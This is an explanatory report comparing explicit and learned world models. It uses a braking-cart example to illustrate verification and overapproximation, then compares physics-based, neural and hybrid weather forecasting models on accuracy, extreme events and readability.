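# Explicit and learned world models: what can be predicted and what can be checked

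## What an explicit world model is and how it differs from a learned one

A world model describes how some part of the world changes and lets its user predict what would happen if an agent took a given action. It takes a state (the facts about the present situation that matter for the question) and an action, and returns the next state. The rules of chess, an engineer's equations for a brake, and a neural network that predicts the next frame from a robot's camera are all world models.

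The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the later history. In the late 1960s the program SHRDLU answered questions about objects on a tabletop using a hand-built "block world", but such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn an approximation of their surroundings from data, without anyone writing the rules. The term is now used so widely that the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus on what a world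 model is or what it should predict.

The mathematical definition of a world model is more settled than the debate suggests. The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) argues that the term covers any system with a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function that links them, whatever its architecture. *General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise counts any approximation of an environment's transition function as a world model. The model must take actions as inputs, so that it can predict what would happen if a car turned left instead of right. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this as one of the properties that separate a world model from an ordinary forecaster. On Dubois's reading, the definition is broad enough to include even a chatbot, with the text so far as the state and the next word fragment as the action, so calling a system a world model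 doesn't imply that it is a good one.

This report distinguishes world models by how they represent the transition function. An explicit world model, also called formal or symbolic, consists of equations, logical rules or program code whose parts have stated meanings. A learned world model is stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, and its parts have no stated meanings. Many learned models predict a latent state, a list of numbers that the network uses internally to represent a situation. Hybrid models put learned components inside an explicit structure or check them against one.

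### One cart, two kinds of model

A cart is rolling across a warehouse floor at 10 metres per second when its brakes come on. The state is its position x and its speed v, and the only action is to brake. If the brakes slow the cart at a constant rate a, it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. With a = 1.5 m/s², the cart stops in 6.7 seconds and travels 33.3 m. The same rule also works one step at a time. After one second of braking, the speed is v − a and the position is x + v − a/2, so this cart is moving at 8.5 m/s and is 9.25 m further on.

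This model is deterministic because it returns exactly one state for each state it is given. Real brakes do not slow the cart at exactly 1.5 m/s² every time, so a more careful engineer might allow any a between 1 and 2. The model then returns a range: after one second the cart is moving at 8 to 9 m/s, and it stops somewhere between 25 and 50 m. Computer scientists call such a set-valued model nondeterministic, which here means that it gives the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, not that it is random.

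The 50 m limit holds even if the braking varies during the stop. The quantity x + v²/2 is the point where the cart would stop if it braked at 1 m/s² from then on. It starts at 50 m and never increases as long as the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 m/s every second, so the cart cannot pass 50 m. A computer can check every step of this proof.

If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 62.5 m to stop and the guarantee fails. The proof is still valid, but a reader can identify the false premise, which is the line that sets a to at least 1. The reader can also correct it. With 0.8 as the lower limit, the bound becomes 62.5 m, and a cart that must stop within 50 m on a wet floor has to start braking at no more than 8.9 m/s.

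Suppose instead that a neural network learned to predict stopping distances from 10,000 recorded stops, all on a dry floor. Such training minimises the average error over the recorded examples, usually the mean squared error, as *WoW* (2025) describes for a robot's world model. The network's predictions may end up within 20 cm on average, but on the wet floor it still predicts about 33 m, which is 29 m short. If one of the 10,000 stops had been on a wet floor, missing it by 29 m would have added only about 3 mm to the average absolute error. A network can therefore have a small average error and still be far off in a rare condition, and none of its weights is labelled "dry floor". The Shanghai team notes that, for physical systems in general, the failures that matter most for safety may never appear in the training data.

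Equations are not necessarily more accurate than a network. The rule with a = 1.5 makes the same 29 m error on the wet floor as the network. Writing the model out showed its reader where to look for the fault, but the bound came from replacing a single value with a range. A network given the floor's wetness as an input and trained on enough wet stops might well predict better than the formula.

Learned models can become less accurate under distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which someone uses it. Measurements show that the size of the effect varies. *Generalizable and Fast Surrogates* (2025) tested models of a soft robot arm whose load and tilt changed after training. With an added 200 g and a tilt of 45 to 90 degrees, the position error of a purely learned network more than doubled, while a network trained with built-in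 physical knowledge remained only slightly worse than the full equations. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested models that generate video from actions. It found almost no loss of accuracy when a simulated cube moved into unfamiliar conditions, but a large loss for unfamiliar movements of cloth. With unfamiliar amounts of water, the model generated pouring scenes that looked right but had the wrong fill level. A good score under the old conditions therefore gives little indication of which changes will make a model less accurate.

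### Probabilities, and what to do without them

A model can also return a probability for each possible next state. The standard form is the Markov decision process, which assigns a probability distribution over next states to each pair of state and action. If the warehouse's records showed that all values of a between 1 and 2 were equally likely, the chance of a stop within 40 m would be 75%, because a must be at least 1.25 to stop within that distance.

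Often there are no such records. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1050 kg. They argue that, with no information about which values are likelier, there is no logical justification for assigning a probability to how the car will behave. This kind of uncertainty, where the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not, is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Ordinary probability can describe the variation between one stop and the next once somebody has measured how often each value occurs. It can also describe ignorance when there is some basis for saying how likely each possibility is. If an engineer knows only that a lies between 1 and 2, the chance of the cart stopping within 40 m could be anything from 0 to 1, but the 50 m bound still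 holds.

The two kinds of uncertainty can occur together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models in which each transition has a set of possible distributions instead of one. Badings and colleagues work through a small example in which an action leads to one of two states, the first with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of reaching the first state is 0.6, not 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one and the second can be at most 0.4. A cautious planner chooses the course of action with the best worst case.

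*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with proofs of safety, uses this most general form. It defines a world model as a function from a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. The simpler forms are special cases of this definition.

| Form | What the model returns | The cart's speed, one second after braking from 10 m/s |
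|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One next state | 8.5 m/s |
| Probabilistic | One distribution over next states | Between 8 and 9 m/s, all values equally likely |
| Set-valued | A set of next states | Between 8 and 9 m/s |
| Set of distributions | Several possible distributions | 9.2 m/s if the floor is wet, otherwise 8 to 9 m/s, with a chance of a wet floor somewhere between 0 and 10% |

From the last row, we can conclude only that the cart overshoots 50 m with a probability of at most 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets to model human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could write a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, so they propose listing a class of things a person might do and proving the system safe for every one of them.

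### Sound overapproximation and the gap that remains

A set-valued model is a sound overapproximation of a real system if its set contains every outcome that the system can produce, even if it also contains others. Proofs of safety carry over from such a model to reality because the real system cannot reach anything that the model cannot reach, a reason that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) gives in terms of outputs. "Exactly 1.5" is not sound for any real brake, but "any a between 1 and 2" is sound for the warehouse if every brake stays within those limits on every floor there.

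A model can be sound but useless, for example if it allows the cart to end up anywhere. Lowering the limit on a to 0.5 makes the model cover the wet floor, but it also raises the distance bound to 100 m, which may be longer than the building. Allowing extra outcomes can also lose information about how the cart's speed changes over time. After one second the cart's speed is between 8 and 9 m/s, and after two seconds it is between 6 and 8 m/s. Those two ranges alone would allow a cart to travel at 8 m/s at both moments, although no cart in the model does. Separate ranges are enough to show that the cart never passes 50 m, but a claim about how one moment follows from another needs a model that encloses whole histories, a stricter property called trace conformance.

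Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a model of this type for a real car brake. On a test bench, they recorded eight braking runs from the equivalent of 100 km/h, with the same disk and pad but different temperatures and surfaces, including wet and corroded ones. No single deterministic model fitted them all. One set of equations fitted to six runs at once had a mean squared error for brake pressure roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to single runs. The researchers then let the uncertain terms in the equations vary, and computed limits that enclosed all six runs while keeping the predicted ranges small. Those ranges also enclosed the two runs they had held back.

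The result is encouraging but modest, because both held-back runs were dry and so did not test a surface that the fitting had left out. The method guarantees that, on average, the chance that the ranges enclose a new run is at least 1 − p/(n + 1), where p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of recorded runs. With only the six limits counted as parameters, six runs give 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, and reaching 99% would take 599 runs. The guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs are far too few for a useful guarantee. When they doubled a setting in the pressure controller, the next run left the predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start, and they had to widen the limits.

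The same technique can bound the error of a learned component. The researchers built a hybrid model by replacing the equations for the hydraulic unit with a small neural network. They added error terms of limited size to the network and enlarged them until the predicted ranges enclosed every recorded pressure. These ranges were wider, and so less precise, than those from the physical equations, because the network lacked physical knowledge of the unit.

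According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from a model to the real system if and only if the model's reachable outcomes enclose the real system's. For a physical system, one can check this only on a finite number of samples, so more data can reduce the uncertainty but never prove the match in general. A proof inside the model cannot remove the model-world gap, the difference between what the model predicts and what the world does, because the proof assumes the model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to quantify the effect of this gap. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is at least 99% over ten steps and 37% over a thousand. The value of ε has to come from observation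 or judgement, so the result still depends on an estimate that the proof cannot supply.

### Explicit, accurate, audited, verified

People often confuse these four properties. A model is explicit if its parts have stated meanings, and accurate if its predictions come close to what happens. In an audit, people read the model and judge whether its assumptions fit the world. Verification produces a machine-checkable proof that, according to the model, a system meets its specification, or a proven bound on the probability that it does. The specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, such as "the cart stops within 50 m".

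The cart example shows that explicitness and accuracy are separate properties. The network predicts accurately on dry floors but isn't explicit, while the rule with a = 1.5 is explicit but wrong on wet floors. A computer can verify the 50 m proof without any audit, because checking the algebra requires no information about floors. A warehouse manager who asks what happens after the floor is cleaned is auditing, and may find in a minute a fault that proof checking would not reveal. Audits can also miss faults. Suppose everyone correctly agrees that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 m/s every second on a dry floor, but the planning software reserves only 40 m for a stop. The assumptions pass the audit, yet the cart can still hit the wall. An attempt to prove that 40 m is enough would immediately fail at a = 1.

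*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for the distances that automated cars should keep, does not run into the car ahead. Each car in the model may choose any acceleration within stated limits, and the proof covers all the choices. The core of the proof is the cart's argument with a second vehicle added. It shows that the rear car, under its weakest permitted braking, would never stop beyond the point where the front car would stop under its hardest.

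Strauss and Mitsch say explicitly that the proof leaves open whether the model represents real driving. They address this with a runtime monitor, a formula derived from the verified model that takes two measured states and checks whether the model allows the step from one to the other. While the check succeeds, the proof covers the actual car. A monitor for the cart would read the speed every second and check that it had dropped by at least 1 m/s. On the wet floor the speed drops from 10 to 9.2 m/s in the first second, so the alarm goes off. By then the cart has gone 9.6 m, and it needs another 52.9 m to stop. The alarm does not shorten that distance, so a monitor is of little use without a fallback, such as a second brake.

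Sensor error makes the check harder. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, a drop of 0.8 m/s can be measured as a drop of 1 m/s. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses this case, where the quantities needed to judge whether the model is accurate cannot be measured directly.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI will need models of this kind, and they arrange the possible approaches on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of the levels use probabilistic causal models, which record which quantities influence which others and how strongly. A user can then work out the effect of changing one of those quantities. The scale applies to the cart as follows.

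| Level | World model | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the system | A braking controller trained by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The network trained on dry stops |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A network that proposes braking laws and rates v²/2a as likely |
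| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Equations that link floor, tyre and load to a, and that brake engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Limits on a derived from the physics of rubber and concrete |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never sends a command above the brake's rated pressure" |

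Neither Level 0 nor Level 5, the two ends of the scale, uses a world model. At Level 0 nobody has stated the assumptions, while at Level 5 the specification doesn't need any. Level 5 can therefore only cover claims about the system's own outputs. "Stops within 50 m" doesn't qualify for Level 5, because it could be false in a possible world with ice on the floor.

The paper's own ranking orders the approaches by how much safety each would provide "if successfully implemented". It therefore assumes success at every level, although success is surely much harder to achieve at Level 4 than at Level 1. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a black-box simulator may predict stops better than a fully audited set of equations. The boundaries between levels are imprecise too. The paper places hand-built models, such as those engineers write for aircraft controllers, at "Level 4 or 5", which is hard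 to reconcile with Level 5 having no world model. The cart's rule with *a* between 1 and 2 doesn't clearly fit any level. Experts could audit it, which suggests Level 3, but it contains no probabilities, and nobody has derived its limits from physics.

A single system can mix levels, with strict models for its own hardware and looser ones for the people around it. Even a complete Level 4 model would need facts that don't follow from physical laws alone. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on what human cells happen to be like. Similarly, someone or something has to check whether the warehouse floor is wet this morning.

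## Weather forecasting: equations, neural networks and a mixture of both

Weather agencies run explicit and learned world models side by side, start them from the same measurements and score them on the same outcomes. Nobody controls the weather, so these models don't take actions as inputs. They are only one part of a full world model, the rule that turns one state into the next.

### Equations on a grid

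A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and stores a few numbers for each one, such as temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. The laws of fluid motion and heat give the rates at which these numbers change, and a computer adds up the changes in short steps. In the simplest solvers, each step must be short enough that air crosses at most one cell. If the cells are 9 km wide and the jet stream blows at 100 metres per second, a step can last at most 90 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes at least 9,600 steps.

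The usual benchmark comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2022 the centre ran a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, on a 9 km grid and an ensemble of 50 forecasts on an 18 km grid, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon. An ensemble's forecasts start from slightly different states, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

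Every forecast needs a starting state, but instruments don't cover every cell. Data assimilation fills the gaps by correcting an earlier forecast with new measurements, each weighted by its reliability. If the earlier forecast gives 20°C for a cell, a thermometer there reads 22°C and both have the same typical error, the corrected value is 21°C. Forecasters call the result for the whole globe an analysis. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF starts its ensemble from the analysis plus small perturbations and tunes their size so that the ensemble's spread matches the forecasts' actual errors.

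Many weather processes are too small for the equations on the grid to represent. A 9 km cell, for example, can contain dozens of clouds. Modellers therefore add formulas that estimate the combined effect of clouds, radiation and rain from the average conditions in the cell. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, call these formulas semi-empirical and note that they are still tuned to past weather by hand. The whole model is explicit, but only part of it follows from physical law. It falls short of Level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics.

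### Learning the next six hours

A learned forecaster replaces all of this with a single function,

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, N is a neural network and Δt is often 6 to 24 hours. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give this as the common form of the leading systems. Each output becomes the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes only 40 of them. The training examples come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that applies data assimilation to decades of old measurements. Most networks learn from about 40 years of ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5.

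Google DeepMind's GraphCast represents the globe as a set of connected points that repeatedly exchange information, a method called message passing, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). It predicts one next state. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, refines random noise into one possible next state, then repeats this with new noise to create an ensemble. ECMWF trained its network, AIFS, first on ERA5 and then on the centre's operational analyses. It has used AIFS operationally since February 2025, and an ensemble version since July 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine energy.

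These networks still depend on explicit models. A physics-based model with 31 km cells produced ERA5, and the AIFS ensemble starts from the same initial states as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the first networks that forecast directly from observations, but most of the networks in use need to start from another system's estimate of the current atmosphere.

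### Scores and costs

The Korean survey *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on more than 90% of 1,380 measures and that GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Both figures come from the developers' own studies, published in 2023 and 2024.

Wessel and colleagues, who did not help build the networks they tested, compared forecasts of the temperature two metres above land throughout 2022. They used the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for ensembles. The score is the average distance between the ensemble members and the observed value, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Without the subtraction, an ensemble could score well by clustering around one guess. In forecasts three days ahead, FGN, a newer Google DeepMind network also called WeatherNext 2, improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 25%, and the operational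 version of GenCast improved on it by 17%.

ECMWF's network now also outperforms the centre's physics-based model on quantities other than temperature. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the network's forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground and of wind at 100 metres stay equally good for about a day longer than the physics-based model's. For wave height, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports an error about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's operational wave model.

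The gap was widest for hurricanes. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US agency NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). The comparison left out ECMWF, a stronger competitor. A year later, Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, still described Google DeepMind's model as the leading one, but noted that other learned models perform quite differently.

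Running a learned model takes little computing and energy. Since December 2025 NOAA has operated a network called AIGFS, which completes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that GFS needs, according to Lee. *Beyond Resolution* puts the energy use of AIFS at about a thousandth of a conventional system's. These reductions apply to the forecast but not to the assimilation that supplies its starting state.

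### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores include few days of dangerous weather, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts only of weather without precedent in the training data. For every grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values in later years that broke those records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, counting neighbouring cells separately.

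Most of the learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a soft cap on the predictions. They found the same pattern for 2018 and in versions of two networks adapted to ECMWF's operational data.

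Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair because it set a single physical simulation against networks trained to output an average. Suppose the old record is 38°C and, on days like today, the temperature reaches 40°C with a probability of 30% and 35°C otherwise. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is 36.5°C, so a network trained to minimize this error never predicts a record. A simulation that gives 40°C on a random 30% of such days and 35°C on the rest would, on average over 100 days, predict nine of the 30 records and raise 21 false alarms. Its mean squared error would be twice the network's.

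Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms for HRES and three learned models over 2022. Zhang was also the lead author of the original study. The table gives the results for heat records, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each actual record |
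|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The models' ranking depends on the score used. HRES generally had the smallest squared error on days when a record was broken, but this measure ignores false alarms. At longer lead times, it ranked last on a score that counts false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. After a statistical correction for each model's systematic errors, the forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. For every 100 actual heat records, HRES missed about 23 fewer than GraphCast but raised about 69 more false alarms, or three for each extra record it caught. A city that would rather issue five needless heat warnings than miss one heatwave would have good reason to prefer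 HRES's mix of errors.

Averaging doesn't fully explain the original result. In the example, the averaged forecast is off by 3.5 degrees on every record day, a squared error of 12.25, while the simulation's squared error on those days averages 17.5. The simulation should do worse even on record days, unless it forecasts extremes too often or contains information that the network missed. HRES did forecast too many heat records, but it forecast almost exactly as many cold and wind records as occurred and still generally had the smaller error on those record days. This points to a real weakness in the single-forecast networks, although Biegert and colleagues caution that their reference data may slightly favour HRES.

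The newer networks avoid much of the problem by producing ensembles. Wessel and colleagues scored each ensemble's forecast probability of a heat record using the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, FGN scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for FGN and 11 to 21% for GenCast. None of these ensembles is a sound overapproximation, because real weather regularly falls outside each of them.

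This result also depends on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, and both networks had trained on earlier data of that kind. For 2022, that analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When they scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the networks' advantage became inconsistent. They then used readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither network had trained on directly. FGN again beat ECMWF's ensemble on records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast beat it by 7% and 16%.

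For record heat, the best current evidence therefore favours the learned ensembles. That evidence covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid. Nobody has settled whether the learned ensembles are also better for record cold or wind. Zhang's team is now testing ensemble networks, according to Physics World.

### Storms in the right place with the wrong strength

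In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. They scored each ensemble by how densely its predicted positions clustered around the storm's true position. In 2025, FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast beat it on 78%. Both networks also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

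But both networks underestimated the peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. The training data may be part of the cause, since cyclones are too weak in ERA5 itself. The developers later fine-tuned both networks on ECMWF's sharper analyses, but the predicted intensities remained close to ERA5's. When Chalumeau and colleagues set aside the errors in strength, the networks did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure.

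A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence about storms without precedent. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of the neural network FourCastNet. The retrained network forecast ordinary weather about as well as before but could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast such storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention, fits this explanation.

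Storms can also take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Simon (2026), in *AI and weather forecasts*, describes the blizzard that hit New York in February 2026. GFS predicted heavy snow several days ahead while the learned models' forecasts were less certain, but one storm is not enough to tell which type of model handles blizzards better.

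### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, small errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because each further reduction in the starting error adds less time to the forecast. Physics-based models reproduce this effect. In the learned models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, tiny errors grow at the same exponential rate whatever their size. If the atmosphere behaved this way, every tenfold reduction in the starting error would extend the forecast by the same number of days, without limit.

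The researchers also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Friction and mixing erase information about the past, so solving the equations in reverse makes small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless gave useful estimates up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

They trace both oddities to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this with the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified set of equations that couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones, by training twelve identically designed networks on different selections of its data. The networks trained on only the slow variables forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect, even when the time step was as short as the solver's. When a network was trained on all the variables at the solver's time step, its errors grew rapidly, much as in the real system,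 but it forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately.

The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The forecast stays useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, although error growth looks more physical with the shorter steps. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment because the one-hour model also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

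Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without the rapid error growth that comes with simulating those processes. A network can therefore lack a physical property and still produce better forecasts, at least for large weather patterns a few days ahead. The missing property is a bigger concern in an ensemble meant to show how uncertainty grows, or in a climate simulation over decades. A later section covers other networks that predict well without learning the underlying law.

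### NeuralGCM: a network inside the equations

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues built at Google, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and replaces the hand-tuned formulas with a neural network. Its solver tracks temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, and the rotation and divergence of the horizontal wind. It uses the primitive equations, a standard simplification that assumes the weight of the air balances the vertical pressure difference.

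A neural network estimates the effects of processes the grid cannot resolve, including clouds, radiation and rain. It takes the values in one vertical column of the atmosphere, together with sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice, and returns a correction to the rate at which each quantity in that column changes. The model uses the same network for every column. At each step, the solver adds the corrections to the rates given by the equations and uses the results to calculate the next state of the atmosphere. To reduce computation, the model typically recalculates the corrections only once every 30 minutes of simulated time.

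Earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then inserted it into an existing model, which could make the simulation drift or become unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver so that a computer can calculate how the forecast error depends on each weight in the network, through hundreds of simulation steps. This let them train the network inside the running model, starting with six-hour forecasts and gradually lengthening them to five days.

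In the hybrid model, only the equations govern how wind carries heat and moisture from one column of air to the next, because the network can change only the column it is working on. An analyst can therefore separate the water that arrives on the wind from the water the network adds or removes, and calculate the difference between rainfall and evaporation. The analyst cannot calculate either amount separately, because the network outputs only their combined effect.

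This separation of solver and network does not bound the error of the network's corrections, and processing each atmospheric column separately does not by itself make the corrections conserve water or energy. The hybrid brake model of Lützow and colleagues had explicit error terms wide enough to enclose every recorded run. NeuralGCM's ensemble version represents uncertainty with random inputs, which produce a range of forecasts but no guaranteed bounds on the weather. Learned corrections are also applied where data enter and leave the solver, so the final forecast does not come from the equations alone.

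On 732 forecasts from 2020, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the smallest errors over the first one to three days. NeuralGCM's ensemble version beat ECMWF's ensemble on almost all variables and lead times up to 15 days, with a grid about eight times as coarse. NeuralGCM's forecasts were also more physically realistic than those of the pure networks. Away from the equator, the effects of pressure differences and the Earth's rotation on large-scale wind nearly balance. GraphCast's error in this balance grew with lead time, while NeuralGCM's barely changed after the first few days. HRES reproduced the balance slightly better than both.

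Keeping the equations may also help a model forecast years outside its training data. Kochkov and colleagues tested versions of GraphCast and NeuralGCM that had been trained on data up to 2017 on the years 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors tended to increase with distance from the training years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. According to KIT (2026), the university where Zhang works, Zhang's team also lists hybrids among the possible remedies for poor forecasts of record-breaking weather, along with adding simulated extremes to the training data.

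The evidence on extremes is less encouraging. NeuralGCM underestimated the most extreme values of rainfall minus evaporation in the tropics. Wessel and colleagues tested its ensemble forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. The ensemble beat ECMWF's at most thresholds, but they could not establish a difference for record heat. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that NeuralGCM also lacks the butterfly effect. It solves its equations on a coarse grid and leaves the small processes through which errors would grow fastest to the network.

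### Does accuracy cost readability?

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict, because simple, readable functions are seldom the best predictors. He contrasted a culture that assumes a model of how nature produces the data with one that treats the mechanism as unknown and judges an algorithm by its predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, where simple models often predict as well as complex ones.

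Weather forecasting at first seems to support Breiman, since unreadable networks now have the best average scores. But much of their lead over the equations disappears after a readable correction. Wessel and colleagues adjusted ECMWF's ensemble separately for each place and lead time, with a formula of six coefficients. If m is the ensemble's mean and s² its variance, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

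mean = a + bm + a yearly cycle, and variance = γ + δs².

Two of the formula's coefficients represent the yearly cycle. The formula improved the three-day temperature score by 14%, compared with 17% for GenCast and 25% for FGN. Comparing a network only with the raw physics-based output would overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable formula. The networks still did better on record heat, where GenCast improved the Brier score by 21% and FGN by 24%, compared with 14% for the formula.

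NeuralGCM keeps readable equations for the large-scale motion and still matches the best networks in the first days of a forecast. The gap in accuracy between ECMWF's physical model and those networks therefore seems to come from the model's hand-tuned formulas for clouds and other small processes, which have the weakest basis in physical law. This is an inference from one system, which also differs from ECMWF's model in its training and its starting data.

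Breiman's claim therefore holds for the forecasts available today, but not for every part of a forecasting model. This doesn't refute Rudin, who rejects only a *necessary* trade-off and whose strongest examples involve tables of data with far fewer inputs than a global weather map. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a different trade-off, between forecast accuracy and physical fidelity. A readable model could also gain accuracy by leaving out small processes, if someone found formulas that captured their average effect well enough.

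### What an audit of a forecasting code involves

Physics-based models are also hard to read in practice. Kochkov and colleagues count 376,578 lines of code in FV3, NOAA's atmospheric model, and 5,417 in GraphCast. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need nearly 1,900 hours, about a working year, to read FV3 once. GraphCast's code would take 27 hours, but it describes only how the network is built and run. What the network has learned about weather is stored in its weights.

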